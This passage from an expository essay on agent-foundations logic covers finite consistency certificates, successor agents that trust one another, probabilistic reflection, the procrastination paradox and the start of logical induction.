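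Pudlák later reduced the length to a multiple of n for some theories. Defining truth up to depth d, and proving that the definition works, takes about d² symbols. If T can prove a contradiction in n symbols, it can also prove one using formulas no deeper than a multiple of √n. T therefore needs a truth definition only up to that depth, which takes about a multiple of n symbols. A shortcut also replaces the n separate applications in step 3 with a proof of about (log n)² symbols.

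The improved bound requires T to have finitely many axioms and to be able to code any finite sequence of its objects as a single object, which even very weak theories of arithmetic can do. The logic must also include the *C-rule*, which lets a prover who has shown that something has a certain property write "let c be such a thing" and reason about c, as mathematicians constantly do.

The improved bound does not cover Peano arithmetic or the set theory ZFC, because they have infinitely many axioms, but the polynomial bound does. An agent that wanted to use ZFC could use Gödel–Bernays set theory instead, which has finitely many axioms and proves the same theorems about sets.

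The same method also lets T prove □ₙφ → φ, a bounded form of the soundness schema. If φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then by step 3 φ is true according to Trₙ, and T can prove that this holds exactly when φ does. Under the conditions above, if φ is short, the length of the proof of □ₙφ → φ is again roughly proportional to n. We call a proof of □ₙφ → φ or of Con(n) a *certificate* for n.

### Why a certificate cannot be very short

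A bounded version of Gödel's argument shows how short a certificate would have to be to make T inconsistent. As before, E(n) is the number of symbols T needs to check a proof of n symbols. Let R be a sentence meaning "R has no proof in T of at most n symbols", so that T proves R ↔ ¬□ₙR. Let d be n + E(n) plus a small allowance for joining proofs together.

1. Suppose R has a proof of at most n symbols. Adding a few symbols to it gives a proof of ¬□ₙR. Checking it gives a proof of □ₙR, with E(n) symbols. Together they make a contradiction of at most d symbols.
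2. T can reason through step 1 in general terms, without having any proof of R. So T proves "if □ₙR, then T has a contradiction of at most d symbols", and this takes only a multiple of lg n symbols.
3. Now suppose T has a proof of Con(d) with c symbols. Combined with step 2, it gives a proof of ¬□ₙR, and hence of R, with c symbols plus a multiple of lg n.
4. If that total is n or less, R has a proof of at most n symbols after all, and by step 1 T is inconsistent.

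In a consistent theory, a proof of Con(d) must therefore have more than n − c lg n symbols, for some constant c. If E(n) is 9n, then d is about 10n, and a certificate must be at least about a tenth as long as the proofs it covers. If E(n) is n², the lower bound on the certificate's length is only about √d symbols.

The bound depends almost entirely on how much checking increases the length of a proof. In *Goedel's Second* (2017), Friedman recalls assuming in 1979 that checking squares the length, and using the checking step twice, which gave a lower bound of n^(1/4). Using the step only once raises this to √n. Friedman now thinks the true length after checking is much closer to n, probably n times a logarithmic factor. Pudlák's best lower bound, for logic with the C-rule, is a multiple of n/(log n)². For theories that meet all the conditions, the shortest certificate therefore has between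 about n/(log n)² and n symbols, up to constant factors.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the lower bound, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out. If T could prove "Con(n) holds for every n", then substituting a particular number for n would give a proof of Con(n) with only about log n symbols, which is shorter than the lower bound allows when n is large.

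T does, however, have a short proof that a certificate exists. Pudlák shows that T proves "Con(n) is provable" in a multiple of log n symbols, because either T is inconsistent and proves everything, or it is consistent and can prove Con(n) by checking every candidate proof. But getting from "Con(n) is provable" to Con(n) requires an instance of the soundness schema, so the agent still has to write out a certificate.

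### What happens if trust is too cheap

A designer might try to save the agent this work by adding every sentence of the form □ₙφ → φ to T as an axiom. Unlike the full soundness schema, these axioms apply only to proofs of limited length, but whether they are safe depends on how many symbols it takes to use one.

Take the argument behind Critch's parametric theorem, with a contradiction, ⊥, in place of p(k). Its three length limits can be g(k) = k, h(k) = k² and f(k) = k³, provided that checking a proof of k symbols takes fewer than k² symbols. With k = 1,000, the limits are a thousand, a million and a billion. The argument then runs as before until T has proved

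□_g ψ(k) → □_f ⊥,

where ψ(k) is the self-referential sentence "if I have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then ⊥". The next step uses the new axiom □_f ⊥ → ⊥, and this is where its cost matters.

If using the axiom adds only its own length to a proof, the main part of that length is the numeral for a billion, which has 30 binary digits. Leaving aside a fixed overhead, which stops mattering for larger k, T has proved ψ(k) in about 30 symbols. That is well within the limit of 1,000, so T can check the proof, conclude □_g ψ(k), and derive ⊥, which means that axioms this short to use make T inconsistent.

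If using the axiom takes a billion symbols, the proof of ψ(k) has more than a billion symbols. The next step needs a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, so the derivation fails. Changing the three functions doesn't help, because the argument always needs f(k) to be larger than g(k). So if trusting proofs of n symbols takes n or more symbols, the proof of ψ(k) will always exceed its length limit.

A shorter proof of the self-trust statement can still be too long for the argument to work. In this example, any length above about 1,000 symbols is too long. A less wasteful choice of limits extends the argument to longer proofs. If checking an n-symbol proof takes n² symbols, g can be as high as about 31,600 while f remains a billion. The bounded Gödel argument gives the same figure, since √(10⁹) is about 31,600.

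The failure of one derivation does not prove that axioms are safe when using them adds a lot to proof length. The agent does not need to settle that question, because T already proves □ₙφ → φ for each n. By Pudlák's upper bound, the length of this proof is roughly proportional to n under the right conditions. The agent can therefore have bounded self-trust without adding axioms that might introduce an inconsistency.

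### Reading an old notebook

Bounded self-trust solves the problem of the agent that finds φ in its notebook but no longer has the proof. The agent knows how much it can write, so if it has never had room for a proof of more than n symbols, it knows that the proof it found had at most n symbols and that □ₙφ is therefore true. It writes a certificate for n, obtains □ₙφ → φ, and concludes φ.

The certificate may well be longer than the lost proof, especially if that proof was short, because the certificate's length depends on n, the length of the longest proof the agent could have written. For an agent with room for a million symbols, n is a million even if the lost proof had only ten thousand.

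A certificate saves the agent from having to search for a lost proof. To find a proof of 1,000 symbols by brute force, in a language with 100 characters, the agent might have to try 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings. A certificate follows a fixed recipe, so a program could print one without searching. If certificates for n had 10n symbols, the agent would only have to write 10,000 symbols. A clever prover might find the old proof much faster than brute force would, and if the theorem is easy, it would do better to prove it again.

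An agent does not need a new certificate for each entry in its notebook. In Pudlák's construction, θ(n) covers every formula with a proof of at most n symbols, so the agent can prove θ(n) once and then add a short argument for each entry. Pudlák also studies a *finite reflection principle* of this kind, in which one sentence for each n yields short proofs of bounded soundness for a class of simple formulas.

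All this assumes that the notebook is accurate. If someone else has written in it, or the agent's memory has decayed, □ₙφ may be false, and no certificate about T would reveal that.

### Can a parent certify a successor with the same budget?

Tiling is more demanding than rereading a notebook. Suppose the parent and its successor both reason in T, and neither can write a proof longer than N symbols. Before building the successor, the parent needs a certificate for N that is itself no longer than N symbols.

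A single certificate, θ(N), covers every action the successor might take, because it applies to all formulas with short enough proofs, including "action b achieves the goal" for every b. This satisfies the Vingean principle, since the parent does not have to predict which actions the successor will choose. The successor may also be much better than the parent at finding proofs, because the certificate depends on the length of the successor's proofs, not on how it finds them.

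Whether the certificate fits depends on constants that nobody has worked out. Suppose, for example, that N is a billion symbols, about a gigabyte of text, and that T meets the conditions for Pudlák's linear bound.

- Suppose the construction takes 10n symbols. The certificate then has 10 billion symbols, ten times the parent's budget.
- Suppose the constant in the lower bound is 1. Since lg N is about 30, the shortest certificate has at least N/(lg N)² symbols, or about 1.1 million, roughly a thousandth of the budget.

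Both constants are invented. With these values, the certificate the parent knows how to write exceeds its budget, but a much shorter one might exist. If the construction took n/2 symbols, the certificate would use only half the budget. The known bounds describe growth rates, and N/2 and 10N differ only by a constant factor, so the bounds cannot settle whether a certificate fits. Friedman stresses that the finite version of Gödel's theorem, unlike the ordinary one, is sensitive to the details of the formal system, and describes the position on "hard numbers" for systems close to mathematical practice as "rather unclear".

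If every certificate took 10n symbols, the parent could approve a successor with a budget of 100 million symbols, which could approve one with 10 million, and so on down to the eighth successor, which would have 10. The agents' theories would stay equally strong, but their budgets would shrink until the agents could prove nothing useful.

The parent cannot avoid this by keeping a larger budget for certificates than for ordinary decisions. Suppose it may write 10 billion symbols when it designs a successor, while the successor may use only 1 billion when it chooses other actions. The successor will eventually want to design its own successor, which will also take 10 billion symbols. Because building an agent is also an action, the parent must be able to trust the proof behind it. The parent therefore needs a certificate that covers proofs of 10 billion symbols, and writing that certificate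 takes 100 billion.

If a certificate took only n/2 symbols, the parent could instead approve a successor with twice its own budget. The lower bound limits how fast budgets could grow this way. If the bound's constant is 1, a parent with a budget of a billion symbols cannot certify a successor with more than about 1.6 trillion.

For Peano arithmetic in its usual form, the gap between the bounds is wider. The guaranteed certificate is polynomial in n, and if the polynomial were n², a budget of a billion would call for a certificate of 10¹⁸ symbols. (A reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences can learn to believe finite consistency statements without writing certificates, but an agent that acts only on proofs cannot use such beliefs.)

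### Trusting a successor with stronger axioms

Trusting a weaker theory takes only short proofs. If the parent reasons in T together with the axiom "T is consistent", it can prove Con(n) for T, for any n, by substituting n into the axiom. The proof takes a multiple of log n symbols. When n is a billion, that means 30 binary digits plus a fixed overhead. This is the bounded counterpart of the chain of weakening theories.

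Trusting a stronger theory appears to require far longer proofs. Let S be the parent's theory and T the successor's, and suppose T proves that S is consistent. Pudlák discusses the conjecture that, in this case, no polynomial in n bounds the length of S's proofs of Con(n) for T. One reason to expect this is that the second step of the truth-definition method requires a proof that every axiom of T is true, and the parent has no proof of the axioms that make T stronger.

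Joosten asks how one could prove in a theory S that an arbitrary stronger theory T has no short contradictions, other than by listing every short proof in T and checking that none ends in 0 = 1. T might contain an axiom about enormous infinite sets of a kind that S cannot describe, and it would be strange if S had a quick proof even then.

The conjecture also concerns a more practical kind of trust than a theory's trust in itself. Pudlák points out that a consistency proof is useless without a prior reason to believe the theory that supplies it, since an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency. Someone who doubts the parent's axioms therefore learns nothing from the parent's certificate for an identical successor. The parent already relies on those axioms, so it can still learn from the certificate what follows from them. For Pudlák, the important consequence of Gödel's theorem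 is that no single theory can prove the consistency of all the others, and the conjecture is meant as the finite version of this.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes what the conjecture would mean for a sceptic called Ulphia, who accepts only a weak system of reasoning and wonders whether to search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Any proof she accepts would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so it might not persuade her that the search is pointless. Similarly, a parent could certify a stronger successor only if the successor's budget was far smaller than its own, and the gap would widen as the budgets grew.

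Nobody has proved the conjecture, and in *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, Freund (2018) wrote that the main question "remains wide open". A proof would imply that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, and also the stronger statement NP ≠ coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. If the two classes were the same, a single theory would have polynomial proofs of Con(n) for every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can recognize quickly. Joosten calls such a theory a *fast consistency prover*. An agent using one could certify successors far stronger than itself, provided that polynomial growth in proof length is practical. Most complexity theorists think the classes differ.

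The conjecture does not cover every theory stronger than S. Pudlák reports that Pavel Hrubeš used a self-referential sentence to construct a stronger theory whose finite consistency statements have polynomial-length proofs in S. The extra axiom is true and S cannot prove it, but Hrubeš designed it for this purpose and it has no obvious use.

*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a more natural example, which uses the *slow consistency statement*. Peano arithmetic has levels, each allowing induction on more complicated formulas than the one before, and it is consistent if every level is. The slow consistency statement is the weaker claim that level x is consistent if a certain function F has a value at x. F has a value for every x, but it grows so fast that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Peano arithmetic also cannot prove the slow consistency statement,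 and adding that statement as an axiom is not enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Freund and Pakhomov proved that Peano arithmetic has proofs of Con(n), of length polynomial in n, for Peano arithmetic plus its slow consistency statement. A parent that reasons in Peano arithmetic could therefore certify, with a proof of polynomial length, that a successor with strictly stronger axioms will meet no contradiction within its budget. The result also holds for a stronger extra axiom, which lets the successor prove that a certain computation always finishes, though the parent cannot prove this.

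The gain in strength is small. Reaching ordinary consistency takes ε₀ iterations of slow consistency, where ε₀ is an infinite ordinal much larger than ω. Freund and Pakhomov also showed that the central step of their argument is false for ordinary consistency, so their method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture.

A certificate of consistency is also weaker than one of soundness, and the parent may have only a consistency certificate for a stronger successor. In *Provability of Consistency*, Freund (2019) explains that if a theory is fully consistent, its general claims about checkable facts are true, because the theory could verify any counterexample and would then contradict itself. Finite consistency statements do not support this inference in general, because verifying the counterexample might take more symbols than the statement covers.

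Suppose the successor proves in m symbols that a valve controlled by some program will never open, and the parent has a certificate that the successor's theory has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols. If the valve did open at some step, the theory could prove this by tracing the program up to that step. If that proof took fewer than about n − m symbols, the two proofs together would give a contradiction that the certificate rules out. The parent can therefore trust that the valve will stay shut for as many steps as a proof of that length can trace, but not that it will stay shut forever.

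## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the obstacle?

A parent that cannot prove its successor is reliable may still be 99 per cent confident that it is. If that is enough to act on, the parent doesn't need to prove the soundness schema. But an agent that trusts its own probabilities has beliefs about its own beliefs, and some version of Löb's theorem might apply to those too.

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong looked for a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem by replacing provability with probability in its proof. The modified proof fails at one step, and the probabilistic version is false.

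### Löb's proof with probabilities

Add to the theory T a symbol p, where p(φ) stands for the probability that the agent gives to the sentence φ. "φ is provable" becomes "p(φ) is at least r", for some number r below 1. Löb's three properties then have these counterparts:

- (a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ p(φ) ≥ r, for every r below 1.
- (b) T ⊢ if p(φ → ψ) ≥ 1 − s and p(φ) ≥ 1 − t, then p(ψ) ≥ 1 − s − t. When the agent combines two uncertain beliefs, its doubts add up.
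- (c) T ⊢ if p(φ) ≥ r, then p(p(φ) ≥ r − s) ≥ 1 − t, for any s and t above 0. The agent knows its own probability, but only to within a margin s.

A probabilistic Löb's theorem would state, for example, that if T ⊢ p(φ) ≥ 0.9 → φ, then T ⊢ φ. An attempted proof would start with a self-referential sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (p(L) ≥ 0.95 → φ).

1. T gives L → (p(L) ≥ 0.95 → φ) a probability of at least 0.99, by (a), and can prove that it does.
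2. T ⊢ if p(L) ≥ 0.96, then p(p(L) ≥ 0.95 → φ) ≥ 0.95, by (b).
3. T ⊢ if p(L) ≥ 0.96, then p(p(L) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 0.99, by (c) with a margin of 0.01.
4. T ⊢ if p(L) ≥ 0.96, then p(φ) ≥ 0.94, from lines 2 and 3 by (b).
5. T ⊢ if p(L) ≥ 0.96, then φ, by the assumption about φ.

Löb's original proof next uses the equivalence of line 5 and L. Here the two are not equivalent, because L covers every case in which p(L) is at least 0.95, and line 5 leaves out the cases between 0.95 and 0.96. A smaller margin in line 3 narrows the gap, but only a margin of zero would close it.

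The supposed theorem is false, not just unproved, because a contradiction, ⊥, is a counterexample. T proves ¬⊥, so by (a) it proves that p(¬⊥) is at least 0.95. If T can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that p(⊥) is at most 0.05. T then proves that p(⊥) ≥ 0.9 is false, and since a false statement implies anything, T ⊢ p(⊥) ≥ 0.9 → ⊥. By the supposed theorem, T would prove ⊥.

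The counterexample also shows that (c) needs its margin. With no margin the proof would go through, and T would be inconsistent.

The probabilities of ⊥ and ¬⊥ must add up to 1, so a high probability for ¬⊥ rules out a high probability for ⊥. But a proof of ¬⊥ does not rule out a proof of ⊥, and T therefore cannot prove □⊥ → ⊥.

*Comparing Payor & Löb*, a note by Abram Demski, gives an informal reason to expect this result. By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusts its own proofs about φ can already prove φ. Ordinary confidence in one's beliefs has no such consequence, since a forecaster can be confident that her 1 per cent estimate of the chance of snow is accurate.

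### Why the agent cannot know its probabilities exactly

The margin in (c) reflects a real limit on self-knowledge. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this limit in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If G is this sentence, then T ⊢ G ↔ p(G) < 0.3.

The sentence G is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 0.3. If the agent gives G a probability below 0.3 and knows this, it is certain that G is true, so its probability for G is 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.3 or more and knows this, it is certain that G is false, so its probability for G is 0. An agent with exact knowledge of its own probabilities therefore cannot consistently give G any probability.

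Exact knowledge of its own probabilities is a problem for an agent even if it extends only to which sentences the agent is certain of. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, study a basic axiom system called RKf for probabilities of sentences that may themselves mention probabilities. It contains the usual rules for adding probabilities, and a rule that if the system proves φ, it also proves that φ has probability 1. They show that RKf becomes inconsistent if one adds either the axiom that an agent certain of φ is certain that it is certain, or the axiom that an agent less than certain of φ is certain that it is less than certain.

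RKf remains consistent with the converse of the first axiom, which says that an agent that is certain of being certain of φ is also certain of φ. Such an agent can rely on its judgement that it is certain, but it may be certain of something without being certain that it is certain.

### The probabilistic reflection principle

Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, had the idea of allowing the agent an arbitrarily small error about itself. He developed it with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász at a MIRI workshop, where they spent a week proving that one version after another would not work. The version that did work came a day after the workshop should have ended. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A theory still cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a nearly accurate symbol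 for its own probabilities. (One critic later thought that MIRI had oversold the result's relevance to AI.)

Write P(φ) for the probability that the agent actually gives to φ, and keep p for the symbol in the agent's language that is meant to stand for P. The *probabilistic reflection principle* states that for every sentence φ, including sentences that mention p, and all rational numbers a and b,

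if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < p(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, an agent that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is certain that its probability for φ is between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7.

The principle avoids the paradox because its intervals are *open*, meaning they exclude their end points. The earlier sentence G is equivalent to p(G) < 0.3.

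- If P(G) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that p(G) < 0.3, and P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that p(G) > 0.3, and P(G) would be 0.
- So P(G) is exactly 0.3. An open interval that ends at 0.3 does not contain 0.3, so the principle does not make the agent certain that p(G) is on either side.

The agent is certain that p(G) is extremely close to 0.3, and it gives a 30 per cent probability to p(G) being slightly below 0.3. G states that p(G) is below 0.3, so the agent's probability for G is also 0.3, as required.

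The principle also implies a converse. If the agent gives positive probability to the statement that a ≤ p(φ) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would lie in an open interval outside that range, and the agent would be certain that p(φ) lay in that interval too.

The first draft stated the theorem only for sentences that do not mention p. A reader pointed out under Yudkowsky's post that this version is trivial, because an agent could satisfy it with probabilities of 0 and 1 alone. Those values are not enough once sentences can mention p, because the agent cannot give either one to a sentence equivalent to "this sentence's probability is below 0.5". The proof already covered the full language, so Christiano only had to correct the theorem's statement.

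### Why such probabilities exist but no program can compute them

The existence proof treats an assignment of probabilities to sentences as a point in a space with one coordinate for every sentence. An assignment P is *coherent* if models can be weighted so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. The proof below follows the outline in *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guide to the paper by Christiano and his co-authors, with some details filled in.

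1. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every axiom of T. The average of two members of A is also in A, and so is the limit of any sequence of members.
2. For each P in A, list every sentence of the form a < p(φ) < b for which P(φ) really is between a and b.
3. Let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to every sentence on this list. f(P) always has at least one member, because one can take a model of T and let the symbol p stand for P.
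4. The set f(P) has no sudden gaps as P varies. Suppose that P₁, P₂, P₃, ... approach P, that each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), and that the Qₙ approach Q. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is Pₙ(φ) from some point on. From there, Qₙ gives a < p(φ) < b probability 1, and therefore Q does too. So Q belongs to f(P).
5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers functions of this kind, and it guarantees that some P belongs to its own f(P). That P gives probability 1 to every sentence on its own list, which is the reflection principle.

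Step 4 would fail for intervals that include their endpoints, because each Pₙ(φ) could lie just outside the interval while P(φ) was exactly at an endpoint.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a suitable P exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and no program could compute one. Suppose a program could estimate P(φ) for any φ, accurately enough to print "high" when P(φ) is 1 and "low" when it is 0. Let R be a sentence equivalent to "the program prints 'low' when given R". If the program prints "low", T can prove that it does, and therefore proves R. Then P(R) is 1, and the program should have printed "high". If the program prints "high", T disproves R, so P(R) is 0, and the program should have printed "low". This argument applies to any coherent P that gives probability 1 to the axioms of a consistent theory containing arithmetic, whether or not P obeys the reflection principle.

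A program can get closer in a weaker sense. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* looks for an assignment defined by a formula of the original language, so that the agent has beliefs about its own definition rather than about an added symbol. *Limit-computable* means that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right value. But the program cannot determine when a guess is close enough, so an agent that must act at a particular time cannot safely rely on its guesses.

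### Certainty about numbers that do not exist

The reflection principle leads to a strange belief about any sentence H for which T ⊢ H ↔ p(H) < 1. If P(H) were below 1, the agent would be certain that p(H) < 1 and therefore certain of H, which is a contradiction. So P(H) must be 1, and because the agent is certain of H, it is certain that p(H) < 1. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that p(H) > 1 − 1/n for every ordinary number n.

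No ordinary fraction satisfies all these conditions. T can prove that if p(H) is less than 1, it falls short by more than 1/n for some n. So the agent is certain that such an n exists, but it is also certain that it is not 1, that it is not 2, and so on through all the ordinary numbers. Only nonstandard models fit these beliefs, because they contain numbers larger than every ordinary one.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this sentence to prove that every coherent assignment that obeys the reflection principle gives probability zero to any set of *standard theories*. A standard theory is a complete description of arithmetic in which all the numbers are ordinary.

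H also shows why the agent cannot be certain that it obeys the reflection principle in general. The argument for P(H) = 1 used only that principle and the ordinary rules of probability. If the agent were certain that its own probabilities obeyed both, it could repeat the argument about itself, become certain that p(H) = 1, and conclude that H is false, even though it gives H a probability of 1.

A weaker condition called *expectation reflection* avoids this problem. It allows an agent to over- and underestimate its own estimates as long as the errors average out. For some kinds of quantities, an agent can satisfy this condition and be certain that it does.

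### The procrastination paradox

In an endless line of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, at least one has to press a button. It doesn't matter when, but pressing is a slight nuisance, so each agent would rather leave it to a later one.

Suppose first that the agents act on proofs and, contrary to Löb's theorem, each can prove that its successors' proofs are reliable. Agent 0 reasons that agent 1 will either press the button or leave it, and will leave it only after proving that a later agent presses. Because agent 0 trusts that proof, it concludes that somebody will press either way, and leaves the button alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses, and each agent has proved the false statement that a later agent will. This is the *procrastination paradox*, which ordinary proof-based agents avoid only because Löb's theorem prevents them from trusting their successors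 this much.

Probabilistic reflection restores enough trust for the procrastination paradox to return. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* notes that Christiano's logic is vulnerable to the paradox, and a short argument shows why. Suppose all the agents use the same P, which obeys the reflection principle, and each agent presses the button if P assigns less than 99 per cent probability to a later agent pressing it. Let Eₙ be the sentence "agent n or a later agent presses the button".

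1. Suppose P(Eₙ) is below 0.99 for some n.
2. If a later agent presses, Eₙ is true, so P(Eₙ₊₁) cannot be higher than P(Eₙ). It is also below 0.99.
3. By the reflection principle, everyone is certain that p(Eₙ₊₁) is below 0.99.
4. Everyone is therefore certain that agent n presses, so P(Eₙ) is 1, which contradicts line 1.

So P(Eₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n. Each agent therefore leaves the button to the next, and none of them ever presses it.

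The same argument works for any threshold above 0. The agents can also be mistaken without holding a false belief about any particular agent. An agent can be certain that agent 0 won't press, that agent 1 won't, and so on for every ordinary number, and still be certain that *some* agent will. Such an agent puts all its probability on nonstandard models, where the button-presser comes after every ordinary agent in the line.

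The same thing can happen to agents that use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The idea came out of Christiano's logic. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the oracle can consistently answer both that no agent presses the button and that the button eventually gets pressed.

One repair is to set a deadline. If agent 1,000 is the last, it knows that nobody comes after it, so it presses the button. Agent 999 can predict this and correctly leaves the button alone. But the designer must then choose how many steps the agents should care about. If the task is to keep a civilization going, no number of steps seems nearly as good as a future with no limit. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's countdown, agents trust their successors while an unspecified number stays above zero, so the method still relies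 on a deadline.

Discounting is less abrupt. Suppose the value of a press falls towards zero the later it comes. The agent then gains almost nothing from a press that comes after every ordinary step, so to justify waiting, it has to expect a particular later agent to press. The reflection principle makes that expectation hard to get wrong, except where a probability is exactly at a threshold. But such an agent gives little weight to the distant future, where a line of trustworthy successors would be most useful.

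The false hope depends on nonstandard numbers, but an agent that fully obeys the reflection principle cannot restrict its beliefs to ordinary numbers, because of the result about standard theories. Other agents do press the button, but they give up some of the trust in their successors that tiling was meant to provide.

### Payor's lemma for probabilities

Payor's lemma, like Löb's theorem, derives belief from self-trust. It has a similar form but a shorter proof. It states that if T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ. Demski (2023) showed in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* that a version of it also works for probabilities.

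Write Bφ for p(φ) > c, where c is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1. The proof needs two conditions.

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ p(φ) = 1.
- If T ⊢ φ → ψ, then T ⊢ p(φ) ≤ p(ψ).

The lemma then states that if T ⊢ B(Bφ → φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

1. T ⊢ φ → (Bφ → φ), by elementary logic.
2. T ⊢ Bφ → B(Bφ → φ), from line 1 and the second condition.
3. T ⊢ B(Bφ → φ) → φ, by assumption.
4. T ⊢ Bφ → φ, from lines 2 and 3.
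5. T ⊢ B(Bφ → φ), from line 4 and the first condition.
6. T ⊢ φ, from lines 3 and 5.

Payor's proof keeps the threshold at c throughout because line 2 starts from an implication that T has proved. Löb's proof combines uncertain beliefs, which lowers the guaranteed probability. For example, if φ → ψ and φ each have a probability above 0.9, ψ is guaranteed only a probability above 0.8. Payor's proof also doesn't use property (c), the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities.

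Demski was unsure whether the two conditions were consistent with the full rules of probability. The system RKf suggests that they are. Its rule for proved sentences is the first condition. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that if φ → ψ has probability 1, then ψ is at least as probable as φ, and the second condition follows from this result and the rule. They also show that RKf is consistent, but they use an interpretation in which every probability is 0, ½ or 1, so it remains unclear how well the conditions suit an agent with more finely graded beliefs.

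Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, argued that the lemma holds in Christiano's logic. The argument treats "φ has probability 1" and "T proves φ" as equivalent. Demski objected that the sentence H has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable, and Kumar later added a note that the post's framing was "somewhat confused". The argument also has a gap when P(φ) equals c exactly, because the agent then can't use the reflection principle to determine whether P(φ) is above or below c. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference entry last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalization as only a possibility.

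Even if the lemma holds, it does not bring back the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem requires a proof that φ is true if the agent *believes* φ, whereas Payor's lemma requires a proof that φ is true if the agent *trusts itself* about φ, which is much harder to obtain when φ is false. In the ⊥ example, T proves that p(⊥) is 0, so it proves B⊥ → ⊥ and, by the first condition, that the agent trusts itself about ⊥. To satisfy the lemma's assumption, T would then have to prove ⊥. A consistent agent can therefore trust itself about ⊥ and still disbelieve it.

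The lemma is more useful for cooperation. Designers can write programs that cooperate once they trust the group to cooperate, which makes the lemma's assumption true, just as FairBot's code makes Löb's assumption true. Comparing the two results, Demski points out that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because it can depend on exactly which proof system each program uses. Programs that only assigned a high probability to both systems being reliable should be less sensitive to this choice.

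### What a probabilistic parent can approve

Suppose a parent and its successor both use the same P, which obeys the reflection principle, and the successor performs b only if it gives D(b) → G a probability above 0.99. For any particular b, the parent knows the successor's probability to within any margin of error, because the parent assigns the same probability. The successor doesn't need a weaker theory, so the agents' theories don't get weaker with each generation as they did with proofs.

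The margins also need not add up to a large error. The first agent can allow an error of 0.005, and each later agent half as much as the one before it, which keeps the total below 0.01 however long the chain becomes. Ordinary risks still accumulate, such as the chance that a rewrite corrupts the agent's goals.

A probabilistic agent can also be confident of things that T cannot prove. If T's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, T neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, so a coherent P may give T's consistency a probability of 0.999 or 0.001. Neither coherence nor the reflection principle favours the higher number.

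It is harder for the agent to prove that its probabilities are trustworthy. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent system that includes RKf can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ has probability 1" for every φ. The system proves that ⊥ has probability 0, so with this principle it could prove that it never proves ⊥. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem again rules out.

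They leave open whether a consistent system could prove that φ has conditional probability 1 given that the system proves φ. This would amount to proving that every sentence in the soundness schema has probability 1, without proving the sentences themselves. An agent with such a system could be certain that its proofs were reliable and prove that it was certain, but it could not prove that they were reliable.

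Self-trust can also fail for particular sentences. If a sentence G is equivalent to p(G) < 0.3, where p(G) is the agent's probability for G, the agent gives G a probability of 0.3. If it learned that p(G) was at least 0.3, it would conclude that G was false and lower its probability to 0. So even an agent that knows its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, may reject one of them on learning that it holds it.

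A more basic limitation is that a coherent P gives probability 1 to every theorem of T, however long the proof. An agent with such a P has no *computational uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not had time to compute. A successor with the same P and more time to think would assign every sentence the same probability as its parent does. The parent therefore never faces the situation the Vingean principle is about, in which it must trust a judgement it could not have made itself.

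When Yudkowsky announced the result, he warned that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a version of the theory that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using that version.

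## Can a computable reasoner learn to trust its future beliefs?

No program can compute Christiano's probabilities, and they do not change with further computation. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues described a program that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them as it computes more. They proved that it learns to trust the probabilities it will assign later.

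Such a program has to break the ordinary rules of probability while it is learning. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is a theorem. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that provably implies it, so if φ is true, a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit would do better to give φ a probability of 10 per cent.

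### Sentences as assets

The program works in rounds, called days. A *deductive process* gradually reveals the theorems of a theory T. By day n, for example, it might have revealed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. On day n, the program sets a price Pₙ(φ), between $0 and $1, for a share in each sentence φ. The share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent.

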